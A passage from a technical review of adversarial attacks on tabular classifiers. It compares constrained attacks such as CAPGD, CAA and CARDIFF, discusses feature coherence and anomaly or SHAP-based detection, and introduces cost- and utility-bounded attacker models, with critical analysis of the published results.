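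An attack that ignores the rules can bias a robustness test in either direction. Counting its invalid rows as successes makes the model look weaker than it would be against a real attacker. Counting them as failures can make the model look stronger than it is, because an attack that followed the rules might have succeeded on the same rows.

### Repairing a row afterwards, or obeying the rules throughout

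Suppose an attack gets a loan approved by lowering only the debt-to-income ratio, from 0.40 to 0.35. Repairing the row recalculates the ratio from income and debt, which haven't changed, so the ratio returns to 0.40 and the attack is undone. Version A survives repair and becomes version B, but its scaled L2 distance rises from 0.010 to 0.022, which could exceed the budget.

An attack that enforces the rules during the search can react to them. FENCE, an attack on network traffic, groups related columns into families, changes one column in a family and works out the others from it. CPGD, a constrained version of PGD from 2022, builds the rules into the quantity it maximises:

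L(f(x), y) − [c₁(x) + c₂(x) + … + cₘ(x)],

where L is the model's loss. A step that breaks the ratio rule now costs the attack something, so later steps tend to restore the ratio or change other columns.

Other attacks have no explicit rules in the search and rely on a generative model to learn what real rows look like. The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues counts 13 studies that enforce relations implicitly, mostly in this way. It also cites a finding that up to 99% of the rows from such generators broke rules.

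### CAPGD and CAA

CPGD succeeded rarely, so Simonetto and colleagues designed a replacement, CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD). It differs from CPGD in four ways:

- The step size starts at twice the budget and halves when progress stalls.
- The attack runs from the original row and again from a random point within the budget.
- Each step keeps some of the direction of the previous one.
- After each step, an improved repair procedure looks for rules that set a single column equal to a formula, and recalculates that column.

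The repair can push a row outside the budget, in which case the next step pulls it back. The repair doesn't fix other relations, such as one column having to be smaller than another, so the penalties have to handle those.

CAA (constrained adaptive attack) runs CAPGD, then tries MOEVA on the rows that CAPGD failed to break. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered rows, combines and mutates them, and selects for a wrong answer from the model, a small change and few rule violations. It is slower than CAPGD but needs no gradients.

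Simonetto and colleagues tested the attacks on four datasets and five kinds of neural network, with an L2 budget of 0.5. They attacked only the class that matters in each case, such as phishing addresses or loans that borrowers failed to repay. These are the accuracies on that class for one of the networks, called RLN:

| Dataset | Relational rules | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
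| URL (phishing addresses) | 14 | 94.4% | 92.8% | 12.6% | 23.6% | 10.8% |
| LCLD (Lending Club loans) | 10 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| WiDS (intensive care patients) | 30 | 77.5% | 77.3% | 61.8% | 67.7% | 60.9% |
| CTU (botnet traffic) | 360 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

Over all datasets and networks, CAPGD broke every row that CPGD broke, and about 6,600 that neither CPGD nor LowProFool could. But part of this advantage may come from CPGD's rapidly shrinking steps and not from how CAPGD handles the rules. In a run of ten steps, CPGD's step size starts at a tenth of the budget and shrinks tenfold each time. If every step has exactly that length, the whole run covers only 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, or about 11% of the budget.

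The repair step mattered only on the loan data. Removing it raised robust accuracy there from 6% to 30% for one network (TabNet) and from 3% to 18% for another (VIME). The step probably mattered there because some of the loan data's rules define one column by a formula, as the ratio rule does.

The botnet data was the hardest to attack. One of its rules requires two sums, involving 90 columns in total, to give the same number of sent packets. That rule alone stopped CAPGD on every network. The repair step can't enforce it because neither side of the rule is a single column.

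MOEVA did better on the botnet data when it ran longer. With ten times as many generations, CAA cut RLN's robust accuracy from 94.0% to zero and VIME's from 40.8% to 0.2%, so RLN's original score was high only because the search was short. TabTransformer and another network, STG, stayed above 95%, either because they are robust or because the search was still too weak.

Because MOEVA needs no gradients, CAA also works on decision trees. It reduced the accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, from 68.3% to 9.1% on the loan data and from 97.3% to 76.3% on the botnet data.

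The L2 budget limits all these results. If the distance includes one-hot columns, a budget of 0.5 rules out every change of category, because switching a single category moves the row a distance of 1.41.

### TabularBench and the order of models

TabularBench uses CAA to compare more than 200 models. It adds a fifth dataset, of Windows programs, which has 24,222 columns but only seven rules. Most of these rules involve a very large number of columns. None of the malware models lost more than two percentage points of accuracy under attack. The longer searches on botnet data are a reason to be cautious about Simonetto and colleagues' claim that these models are completely robust.

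Accuracy on unaltered rows was a poor guide to robustness. With ordinary training, the five networks correctly classified between 66.4% and 69.5% of the bad loans. Under attack, they correctly classified between zero and 53.6%, and STG, the least accurate network without an attack, was the most accurate.

In the benchmark, Simonetto and colleagues also compared each model's robustness against attacks that ignore the rules with its robustness against attacks that obey them. With ordinary training, they found no relation between the two. With extra synthetic data and adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, they found a linear relation for only three of the five kinds of network. Someone who picked a model for its robustness against attacks that ignore the rules could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

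In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, the ranking of models by robust accuracy changed with the rules the attack had to obey. When CAPGD had to obey only the botnet data's 34 rules on packet size, RLN's robust accuracy was 75.3%, well behind STG and TabTransformer. Under all 360 rules, RLN ranked first with 97.8%, but CAPGD no longer succeeded on any row, so this second ranking is just the ranking by clean accuracy. Adding rules can therefore make a model look more robust only because the attack fails.

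Attacking a single class creates a different problem, because a model that assigns every input to that class would score 100% under any attack. After adversarial training, TabNet kept 91.8% accuracy on phishing addresses under attack, the best result of the five. However, TabularBench's appendix reports only 70% accuracy and 63% precision for it on all unaltered addresses, which means it flagged about 59% of the legitimate ones. Robust accuracy on one class should therefore be reported with the false-alarm rate.

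### Refinement with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and in doing so learns what ordinary data looks like. Dogoulis and colleagues use one to pull altered rows back towards the rules. Their method, CARDIFF, alternates between a few PGD steps, which push the row towards a wrong answer, and a few denoising steps. Each denoising step also moves the row in the direction that reduces the violation score V fastest. They tested it on TabularBench's loan data with six relational rules:

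| Attack | Robust accuracy | Average violation score |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

Lower is better for the attacker in both columns. CARDIFF had by far the lowest violation score and fooled the model more often than plain PGD.

CAPGD's score is odd, because CAPGD uses penalties and repairs but did five times worse than PGD, which ignores the rules. Units may explain some of the gap, because a single violation of 12 months adds 144. CAPGD's designers also judge it with a filter, which counts a badly broken row as a failure however large its score. The comparison doesn't give the share of valid rows for any attack, so CARDIFF's 1.8 could mean that most of its rows were valid or that none were.

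CARDIFF also needs rules with usable gradients. Dogoulis and colleagues say discontinuous or combinatorial rules would need smoothing or a separate correction step, which introduces its own errors.

### Changing the row or changing the real thing

The attacks above all edit the row directly. A real attacker usually edits something else, such as a program file or an application form, and the model's owner calculates the row from it. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, call editing the row a feature-space attack and editing the object a problem-space attack. If z is the object and φ is the calculation that turns it into a row, a problem-space attack looks for a series of edits T such that

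f(φ(T(z))) ≠ y.

For a loan, z is the application form, and φ may include dividing debt by income, in which case no form produces version A.

Working on the object is harder in other ways. The calculation φ usually can't be reversed, so an attacker who finds a promising row may not be able to build a file that produces it. Dyrmishi and colleagues also cite conditions from Pierazzi and colleagues (2020). The attacker must be able to make the edits, and the edits should largely preserve what the object means or does, look plausible to a person inspecting it, and survive any preprocessing. A deliberate typo fails the last condition if a spelling checker corrects it.

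### Training on impossible examples

Realistic attacks can be very slow. AIMED, which edits Windows malware without changing its behavior, took 45 seconds per example, while PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter a row of features. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore asked whether training on quickly made, unrealistic examples protects a model against realistic ones.

For text, the cheap attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and the realistic one was TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms. For botnet traffic, they compared PGD with FENCE. None of PGD's rows obeyed the rules for the traffic data, and all of FENCE's did. These are the models' accuracies under the realistic attack:

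| Data | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Offensive tweets | 12% | 19% | 43% |
| News topics | 16% | 17% | 26% |
| Botnet, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | 71% | 100% | 100% |

For text, misspelled examples helped a little, but using four times as many helped no further. A spelling and grammar checker filtered out 87% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7% of TextFooler's. Calling TextFooler's examples "realistic" is still generous, given the grammatical errors that Morris and colleagues found in synonym attacks.

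For botnets, impossible rows protected the models as well as possible ones did, and on Virut they reduced ordinary performance less. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that PGD and FENCE moved rows in nearly the same direction, so a model that learned to resist one also resisted the other. However, the 100% applies only to FENCE, and a longer search like MOEVA's might do better.

For malware, unrealistic examples gave little or no protection, however many the model trained on. They changed the features in different directions from AIMED's examples, and by much smaller amounts. An example that breaks the rules can therefore still be useful for training if it changes the model's inputs in the same way as a realistic attack.

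### What a list of rules leaves out

In 14 of the 19 studies in the 2025 review that enforce relations explicitly, researchers wrote the relations by hand from knowledge of the subject. In the other five, they extracted them from data with regression, correlations or rule-mining software. A pattern in the data isn't always a rule, however. Simonetto and colleagues set the limits of each loan feature at the smallest and largest values in the training set, so an applicant who earned slightly more than anyone in that set would count as invalid.

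The list of rules can vary even for a single dataset. TabularBench gives the loan data nine relational rules in its main text and ten in its appendix, and Dogoulis and colleagues use six. With a shorter list, more rows count as valid, and version A would be valid without the ratio rule. A paper that reports valid successes therefore needs to publish its rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat satisfying the rules as necessary but not sufficient, because a row can satisfy every known rule and still match no real network traffic.

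Rules can also contradict each other. On the loan data, STG's robust accuracy rose from 38.5% to 48.9% when the L2 budget was raised from 1 to 5. An attack should never become less successful with a larger budget. Simonetto and colleagues warn that conflicts between limits and relations can produce invalid rows at large budgets, which would explain the rise.

A defender can exploit the attacker's incomplete list of rules. The review describes a defence that adds new columns calculated from existing ones. Ordinary rows satisfy the new relations automatically, but an attacker who doesn't know about them will probably break them.

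Even a complete list of rules would not guarantee a believable row. Suppose an unemployed 22-year-old applicant reports a monthly income of 15,000, monthly debt payments of 6,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40. Each value is allowed, and the ratio is correct. A lender can't forbid the combination, because a few such people exist, but a loan officer would want to know where the money comes from.

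## Whether the features still fit together

The unemployed 22-year-old's application satisfies every rule but has little feature coherence. Feature coherence is the degree to which a row's values fit together as they do in real data, including in ways that no rule describes. Many of these relations are loose. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an employee's performance rating, which depends on completed projects, client satisfaction and colleagues' feedback, and may also depend on things the attacker doesn't know about.

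Anomaly detection researchers call a row that breaks such relations a dependency anomaly. In *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement*, Kar, Bordoloi and colleagues (2026) describe it as a row that looks normal in each column separately but violates the relations between columns. *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark of anomaly detectors, generates such rows by estimating each column's distribution and drawing each value independently. In a loan table, this could put debt payments of 6,000 next to an income of 2,000, although each figure is common on its own.

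In a January 2026 paper in *Applied Soft Computing*, Itzhakev and colleagues argue that success rate, perturbation size and query count do not measure feature coherence. Their framework has one technique for preserving coherence during an attack and two kinds of test for measuring it afterwards.

### Updating the columns that depend on others

For dependent features whose formula the attacker doesn't know, Itzhakev and colleagues use regression:

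1. Identify the dependent features from knowledge of the subject.
2. For each one, train a regression model on ordinary rows to predict it from the other columns.
3. Whenever the attack changes a row, replace the dependent feature with the model's new prediction.

Suppose a loan table includes a credit score from an outside agency, and an attack raises an applicant's income from 4,000 to 4,200. A regression model trained on other applications might predict that the score would rise from 640 to 643, so the attack would enter 643.

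The study used this step on only four features in one of its three datasets, a set of intensive care records. Two are codes for a patient's body system and diagnosis, and two are the highest and lowest readings of one blood pressure measure. The method assumes that no dependent feature depends on another, but these four look like two linked pairs. A diagnosis usually belongs to a particular body system, and the highest reading can't be below the lowest. A separate model predicts each feature, so the predictions within a pair may contradict each other.

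Regression also suits measurements better than codes. If half of similar patients have diagnosis code 1 and half have code 3, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 2, which could be the code for an unrelated illness. In the published pseudocode, the regression step comes after the step that restores allowed values, so an invalid code such as 2.4 could remain in the row.

The experiments did not include a run without the regression step, so the results don't show whether it made the altered rows more coherent. The pseudocode passes the regression models only to the boundary attack, although the text says both query-based and transfer attacks used them.

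### One detector per class

The tests use class-specific anomaly detection (CSAD). An analyst trains a separate anomaly detector on the ordinary rows of each class, then checks an altered row with the detector for the class the model assigned to it. The reasoning is that an attack changes a row of one class as little as possible, so the altered row may still look ordinary for its original class but not for its new one.

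Suppose debt-to-income ratios range from 0.05 to 0.80 among all applicants and from 0.05 to 0.39 among approved ones. Version A of the loan application is approved with a ratio of 0.40. This ratio is within the range for all applicants but above the range for approved ones, so only the class-specific test flags it.

However, the test flags version A because 0.40 is high for an approved applicant, not because it contradicts the income and debt in the same row. If approved applicants had ratios of up to 0.45, version A would pass. The test would also flag an honest applicant with a ratio of 0.40 whom the model approved.

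Splitting the data by class can make training faster. If a detector's training time grows with the square of the number of rows n, training one detector on each of k equally large classes takes time proportional to k × (n/k)² = n²/k instead of n². The saving shrinks if one class is much larger than the others, and the detector for a small class has few rows to learn from.

### Isolation forest and autoencoder

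Itzhakev and colleagues measure coherence in feature space, meaning from the values in the row, with two detectors. The first is an isolation forest, which consists of random decision trees. Each tree picks a column at random, splits the rows at a random value, and repeats this on each part. A row far from the others is soon alone, while a row in a crowded region takes many splits to isolate. The usual score is

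score = 2^(−h / c(n)),

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the row and c(n) is the number expected in a random tree of n rows. With 256 rows, c(n) is about 10.2. A row that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes only 5 scores 0.71.

The other detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that usually compresses a row into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Because it trains only on ordinary rows, it should rebuild incoherent ones less accurately. The study flags a row when

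reconstruction error > mean error + 2 × standard deviation,

using the errors on a validation set of the same class. If those errors average 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.004, the cutoff is 0.018. About 2.3% of ordinary rows would exceed it if the errors were normally distributed. In practice, the false-alarm rates ranged from 0.07% to 4.99%, depending on the dataset and class. The researchers set the isolation forest to the same rates so that the two detectors were comparable.

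As configured, neither detector was well suited to finding broken relations. The autoencoder's hidden layer had 64 neurons on every dataset, but the smallest dataset has only 23 columns. A hidden layer with more neurons than the data has columns doesn't have to compress the data, so the network can learn to copy incoherent rows as accurately as coherent ones.

An isolation forest can detect an odd combination of two columns only if the splits that isolate the row use both. With the usual 256 rows per tree, a row goes through at most about eight splits. In a table with 115 columns, the chance that eight random splits include both columns of a given pair is about 0.4%, so on average fewer than one of the study's 100 trees would use both.

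The researchers also report setting their forest's "max features" to one. In scikit-learn, the usual software for this method, 1.0 gives each tree all the columns, but the whole number 1 gives it a single column. If they used the whole number, their forest couldn't detect broken relations between columns.

### The SHAP range test

The second kind of test examines how the attacked model reached its answer. A SHAP value is a feature's estimated contribution to one prediction. To calculate it, an analyst gives the model the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages the changes over every possible order.

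Suppose the average applicant has a 50% chance of approval. For one applicant, adding the income raises the chance to 60%, and then adding the debt-to-income ratio lowers it to 42%. In the other order, the ratio lowers it from 50% to 35%, and then the income raises it to 42%. Income contributes 10 points in one order and 7 in the other, which average to a SHAP value of 8.5, while the ratio's contributions of −18 and −15 average to −16.5. The two SHAP values add up to −8 points, the whole change from 50% to 42%.

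For every class c and feature f, Itzhakev and colleagues take the lowest and highest SHAP values among ordinary training rows of that class. They flag an altered row assigned to class c if any feature falls outside its range:

SHAP(f) < min SHAP(f, c) or SHAP(f) > max SHAP(f, c).

They report the share of altered rows with at least one such feature, and the average number of such features per row. Lower figures mean a better attack.

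This test reflects how the model uses the features more than whether they fit together. A feature that the model ignores always has a SHAP value of zero, so the test misses any contradiction in that column. A coherent row can also fail if its combination of values makes one of them unusually influential.

### Three datasets, four models, seven attacks

The study used two public datasets and one from RADCOM, a company that monitors telecom services:

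| Dataset | Rows | Smaller class | Columns | Columns the attacker can edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate (Twitter users) | 4,971 | 544 hateful users | 115 | 109 |
| ICU (intensive care patients) | 83,978 | 7,915 who died | 74 | 45 |
| VideoTQ (video streams) | 54,825 | 10,000 in high resolution | 23 | 9 |

The attacked models were gradient boosting, LightGBM, XGBoost and random forest, which are all built from decision trees. Two of the seven attacks, boundary and HopSkipJump, query the attacked model. The other five are transfer attacks that use a neural network as a surrogate. In each round, they choose two columns to change, along with correlated ones, and look for values that mislead the surrogate while keeping the row close to the original in the surrogate's internal representation. One of the five chooses columns at random, while the others choose the columns that matter most to a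 separately trained model of one of the four types.

The researchers attacked only rows that both the surrogate and the attacked model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class. This gave them 182 rows for Hate and 1,000 for each of the other datasets. They assessed only the successful examples, so some results cover very few rows. Against the random forest on Hate, the transfer attack with random columns succeeded on five of the 182 rows (2.7%), so its SHAP rate of 100% means five out of five.

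### What the two detectors flagged

These are the shares of successful examples that each detector flagged, over the four models:

| Attack | Hate, isolation forest | Hate, autoencoder | ICU, isolation forest | ICU, autoencoder | VideoTQ, either detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 100% | 50% | 95–97% | 50–78% | at most about 25% |
| HopSkipJump | about 50% or less | about 50% or less | 20–30% | rarely above 15% | slightly below boundary |
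| Transfer, random columns | 14–29% | 20–40% | 50–65% | low | near 0% |
| Transfer, important columns | 0–20% | 0–25% | below 30% | below 30% | near 0% |

Itzhakev and colleagues conclude that transfer attacks produce more coherent rows than query-based ones, though not always. The boundary attack's high rates on Hate may have more to do with the size of its changes than with coherence. The query-based attacks changed about 103 columns there, while the transfer attacks changed about seven. The boundary attack starts far from the original, and on Hate it stopped after about 300 queries, compared with HopSkipJump's 120,000, so its examples may have been unfinished.

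The autoencoder's 50% detection rate on Hate came from flagging every boundary example from class 1 (hateful users) and none from class 0. The cutoffs may explain part of this, because the autoencoder's false-alarm rate was 4.99% for class 1 but 0.73% for class 0. A detector that rarely flags ordinary rows will also miss more altered ones. This matters even more on VideoTQ, where the false-alarm rates were 0.07% and 1.45%, so detection rates near zero don't prove that the transfer attacks' rows were coherent.

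*ADBench* avoids choosing a cutoff by reporting the AUC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random ordinary row. Reporting the AUC for each attack and class would show how much the attack's examples overlap with ordinary rows and make results comparable across datasets.

### What the SHAP test flagged

These are the shares of examples with at least one SHAP value outside the range for their predicted class:

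| Dataset | Attacked model | Boundary | HopSkipJump | Five transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Gradient boosting | 100% | 96.7% | 25.6–100% |
| Hate | LightGBM | 58.2% | 78.0% | 40.5–79.7% |
| Hate | XGBoost | 26.4% | 67.6% | 22.0–92.1% |
| Hate | Random forest | 63.2% | 30.8% | 50.0–100% |
| ICU | Gradient boosting | 29.0% | 19.4% | 1.8–10.8% |
| ICU | LightGBM | 4.1% | 3.9% | 2.4–22.3% |
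| ICU | XGBoost | 3.5% | 6.0% | 3.3–6.5% |
| ICU | Random forest | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0–4.0% |
| VideoTQ | Gradient boosting | 5.3% | 9.4% | 0.4–90.3% |
| VideoTQ | LightGBM | 7.3% | 1.5% | 0.6–3.4% |
| VideoTQ | XGBoost | 38.9% | 25.2% | 0.4–31.5% |
| VideoTQ | Random forest | 66.6% | 87.6% | 0–79.0% |

The SHAP test and the two detectors often flag different examples. The isolation forest flagged every boundary example against XGBoost on Hate, but the SHAP test flagged only 26.4%. On VideoTQ, the detectors missed almost all the transfer attacks' examples, while the SHAP test flagged 90.3% of one attack's examples against gradient boosting. Itzhakev and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring both each row's feature values and the model's SHAP values. In their discussion, they also write that examples from several transfer attacks on VideoTQ had anomalous feature values but fairly normal SHAP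 values, which is the reverse of their main result.

The text attributes the 90.3% to the attack that chose columns with LightGBM, but the table lists it under the one that used XGBoost. The table is probably right, because the XGBoost version succeeded on 497 rows, and 449 of 497 is 90.3%. The LightGBM version succeeded on 502 rows, and no whole number of rows out of 502 gives a percentage that rounds to 90.3%.

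Neither kind of attack is consistently better on this measure. The results depend heavily on the attacked model, even for the same attack on the same data. On Hate, Boundary examples had 7.7 anomalous features on average against the gradient boosting model, but 1.1 or fewer against the other three. This suggests that the test measures more than whether a row's values fit together. A model's settings can also affect its SHAP values. The gradient boosting model had a learning rate of 2.5, and any rate above 1 can make each new tree overcorrect the errors of earlier ones.

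### Was the class-specific test better than a single one?

The study compared CSAD with a single test for all classes, but only for SHAP ranges, not for the isolation forest or autoencoder. CSAD had the higher flagging rate in 69 of 84 comparisons. In attacks on the random forest on VideoTQ, CSAD flagged 66.6% of boundary examples and 87.6% of HopSkipJump examples, while the single range flagged none. Itzhakev and colleagues call this a substantial improvement in detection.

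But a class's range can never be wider than the range for all classes together. If SHAP values for income run from −10 to 6 among refused applicants and from −4 to 12 among approved ones, the combined range is −10 to 12. Any value outside the combined range is also outside both class ranges, so CSAD must flag at least as many altered rows as the combined range does, and at least as many ordinary rows. A higher detection rate is therefore evidence for CSAD only if the false-alarm rate is also known.

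In nine of the 84 comparisons, CSAD flagged a smaller share than the single range did, which is impossible if both tests used the same examples. On Hate, for instance, CSAD flagged 81.2% of the examples from one transfer attack against gradient boosting, while the single range flagged 100%. The single-range rate of 62.6% for the transfer attack with five successes against the random forest also conflicts with that count, since a share of five rows can only be a multiple of 20%.

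The statistical tests don't resolve the problem. They are paired tests, which require both methods to use the same examples. For the boundary attack against the random forest on VideoTQ, CSAD flagged about 439 of 659 examples and the single range flagged none. A paired test on those results should give a p-value extremely close to zero, but the appendix gives 0.055.

### How often would the SHAP test flag an ordinary row?

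The study gives false-alarm rates for the isolation forest and autoencoder, but not for the SHAP test. A simple argument that isn't in the paper puts an upper bound on the SHAP test's rate.

Suppose a new ordinary row is exchangeable with the n reference rows of its class, meaning that it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all n + 1. The chance that it has the highest SHAP value for a given feature, and so falls above the range, is at most 1/(n + 1). The same is true of the lowest value. With d features, the chance that the row leaves at least one range is therefore

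P(false alarm) ≤ 2d / (n + 1).

Three-quarters of each dataset went into training, which gives these limits for the smaller class:

| Dataset | Columns (d) | Training rows in the smaller class (n) | Highest possible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 115 | about 408 | 56% |
| ICU | 74 | about 5,936 | 2.5% |
| VideoTQ | 23 | about 7,500 | 0.6% |

The researchers duplicated rows of the smaller class to balance the training data. Copies don't widen a range, so n is the number of distinct rows.

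The 56% is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate for Hate. If all 115 SHAP values varied independently, the rate would be about 43%, and related features would probably lower it further. But the limit is too high to rule out frequent false alarms on Hate. For the larger class, which has about 3,320 training rows, the limit is 7%. The query-based attacks succeeded on all the Hate rows, so half of their examples ended up in each class, and the average limit is about 32%. The SHAP test flagged 26.4% of boundary examples against XGBoost and 30.8% of HopSkipJump examples against the random forest. Both rates are below the average limit, so the test might flag ordinary rows just as often.

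On VideoTQ, by contrast, false alarms of this kind can't explain a rate of 90.3%. This conclusion depends on new rows having SHAP values like those of the training rows, which they may not, because the model was fitted to the training rows. If it has memorised them, ordinary test rows could fall outside the ranges more often than the limit allows. Running the SHAP test on unaltered test rows would show whether they do.

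The number of reference rows also affects comparisons between datasets. Adding rows can widen a minimum-to-maximum range but never narrow it, so a large dataset tends to produce fewer flags than a small one for the same attack. Calibrating the range to flag a fixed share of unseen ordinary rows, such as 3%, would largely avoid this problem.

Itzhakev and colleagues propose these tests as a defence, so the false-alarm rate matters too. Suppose one application in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector flags every adversarial application but also 3% of the honest ones. It would flag about 31 of every 1,000 applications, and about 30 of those would be honest.

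### What preprocessing removed

Before training any model, the researchers grouped features with correlations above 90% and kept one at random from each group. This is common practice, but in a study of whether attacks preserve relations between features, it removes many of the strongest relations. If total debt and mortgage debt had a correlation of 0.95, one of them would be dropped, and no attack could make the two inconsistent. The filter mainly catches nearly linear relations, so a ratio and the two columns it is calculated from might all remain.

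They also removed outliers. This makes the ordinary data tidier than what a deployed detector would receive and could lower the detector's false-alarm rate. In the ICU data, they filled many missing numbers with the column's median, ignoring the rest of the patient's record. Some ordinary rows therefore contain numbers that don't fit the patient's other values, and a detector trained on these rows may learn to accept similar mismatches.

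The researchers used label encoding for categories. *A Comprehensive Survey of Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that detectors' notions of distance, density and dependency all depend on the encoding. With label encoding, one random split can separate categories 1 and 2 from category 3, but isolating category 2 takes two. Renumbering the categories could therefore change which rows the forest flags.

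### Flagged rows and incoherent rows

Anomaly detectors look for unusual rows, which *ADBench* divides into four types: rows far from all the others (global anomalies), rows that are odd compared with their neighbours (local), small groups of similar odd rows (clustered), and dependency anomalies. No detector without labelled examples of anomalies did well on all four. K-nearest neighbours, which measures the distance to a row's kth closest neighbour, did best on dependency anomalies. The local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a row's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, came second. Itzhakev and colleagues mention the local outlier factor as an alternative but didn't use it, and they acknowledge that an isolation forest may miss subtle inconsistencies.

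A detector can be nearly perfect at spotting rows far from the data and much weaker at spotting rows that break the usual relations between features. *Anomaly Detection with Variance Stabilized Density Estimation* (2023) reports AUCs for one detector on 16 datasets, which average 98.9 for global anomalies and 88.3 for dependency anomalies, where 50 is guessing. On Breastw, a breast cancer dataset, the AUCs are 98.2 and 75.6. Such a detector would therefore be more likely to catch an attack that moves a row far from the data than one that makes a small but contradictory change.

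Altered rows may be harder to detect than these artificial anomalies. *ADBench* breaks all the relations between features in a row, while an attack may break only one. *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (2026) comes somewhat closer to an attack by combining blocks of features from different ordinary rows. It also tests anomalies that, like adversarial examples, are easy to confuse with another class. These were much harder to detect for every detector it compared.

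Another approach is to train a model of the joint distribution of the features and flag rows that it assigns a low probability. With images, such models can assign unfamiliar pictures a higher probability than ordinary ones. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports that this problem was rare on 47 tabular datasets and attributes the difference to tabular data having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations than images. It advises care when features are strongly correlated, which is also when a broken relation between them matters most.

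### Predicting each value from the rest

A more direct way to measure coherence is to check whether each value is plausible given the others. *uLEAD-TabPFN* (2026) does this for anomaly detection with TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions on new tables. It first recombines the columns linearly, then compares each resulting value with the one predicted from the others, allowing for the prediction's uncertainty. A value that is ordinary by itself can therefore stand out if it disagrees with the rest of the row. Because the recombination is linear, a high anomaly score can be traced back to the original columns.

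A simplified score for feature j, calculated on the original columns, is

deviation(j) = (actual value − value predicted from the other features) / typical prediction error.

Version A has a ratio of 0.400, but its other columns imply 0.381. If predictions of the ratio are typically off by 0.002, the deviation is 0.019 / 0.002 = 9.5. The ratio column has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so 0.400 is only a third of a standard deviation above the mean. Version B has a ratio of 0.381 and a deviation of about zero.

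However, the score doesn't distinguish impossible combinations from rare ones. If a model predicts an income of 1,200 for an unemployed 22-year-old, with a typical error of 1,000, then an income of 15,000 has a deviation of 13.8. That is higher than version A's deviation, even though the applicant may be telling the truth and version A's ratio is certainly wrong.

An attacker can also aim for a low score. The regression step of Itzhakev and colleagues nearly does this by setting each dependent feature to its predicted value. If the defender's model resembles the attacker's, those features will deviate very little from its predictions. Real values scatter around their predictions, so several near-perfect matches in one row would be suspicious, but a test that flags only large deviations would miss them.

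## What the changes cost the attacker and what they earn

An attacker may care less about how a row of data looks than about the money involved. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) gives the example of a fraud detector that sees a payment's amount and the device that sent it. An attacker starts with a fraudulent $200 payment from an Android phone and edits it until the detector accepts it. It's unclear whether changing the amount to $201 or the device to an iPhone is imperceptible, and the bank never sees the original payment anyway. Kireev and colleagues add that imperceptibility may be irrelevant even where someone can define it. Raising the payment to $2,000 is perceptible, but a bank should worry about that more than about a change to $201.

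They therefore limit the attacker by cost instead of similarity. Researchers had defined attacks this way in the mid-2000s, but mostly switched to norms once adversarial examples for images appeared. Even in papers that kept the word "cost", it sometimes meant a distance. In *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017) set a budget for "feature modification cost" but measured it as the sum of the absolute changes.

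### Cost-bounded and utility-bounded attackers

Let c(x, x′) be what it costs to turn row x into row x′, which is zero only if nothing changes. A cost-bounded attacker looks for a feasible row with

f(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where feasible means that the row obeys the data's rules and the attacker is able to produce it. The budget ε is now an amount of money. In the experiments, the total cost is a sum over features:

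c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x′₁) + … + c_d(x_d, x′_d).

This resembles Gower's distance, but each feature has its own price, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it.

A utility-bounded attacker also considers what the attack earns. If g(x′) is the gain from a successful attack, its utility is

u = g(x′) − c(x, x′),

and the attacker goes ahead only if f(x′) ≠ y and u ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest acceptable profit. If the edits don't affect the gain, this is the same as giving each row its own budget of g(x) − τ.

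Kireev and colleagues don't require the original label to remain correct after an attacker's changes. This makes little difference for payments, because a new phone doesn't make a fraudulent payment legitimate. It matters more for loans, where approval may be correct after a real pay rise.

### Cheap but distant, successful but unprofitable

In their payment data, Kireev and colleagues price a change of device at $0.10, a change of email domain at $0.20 and a change of card type at $20. Suppose two edits would get a certain fraudulent payment accepted:

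| Edit | Features changed | L2 (one-hot) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card type | 1 | 1.41 | $20.00 |
| New device and email domain | 2 | 2.00 | $0.30 |

The new card type is closer to the original under L2 and changes fewer features, but it costs 67 times as much.

Now suppose only a new card type works. On a payment of $15, the attack succeeds but has a utility of $15 − $20 = −$5. On a payment of $200, its utility is $180. A cost-bounded attacker with $30 to spend on each payment would make both attacks, and one with $10 would make neither. A utility-bounded attacker who only wants to avoid a loss (τ = 0) would attack only the $200 payment.

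Measuring cost also removes the penalty that version B of the loan application received for being consistent. If the lender calculates the debt-to-income ratio, only the higher income counts toward the applicant's cost, and the updated ratio adds nothing.

### Finding cheap examples

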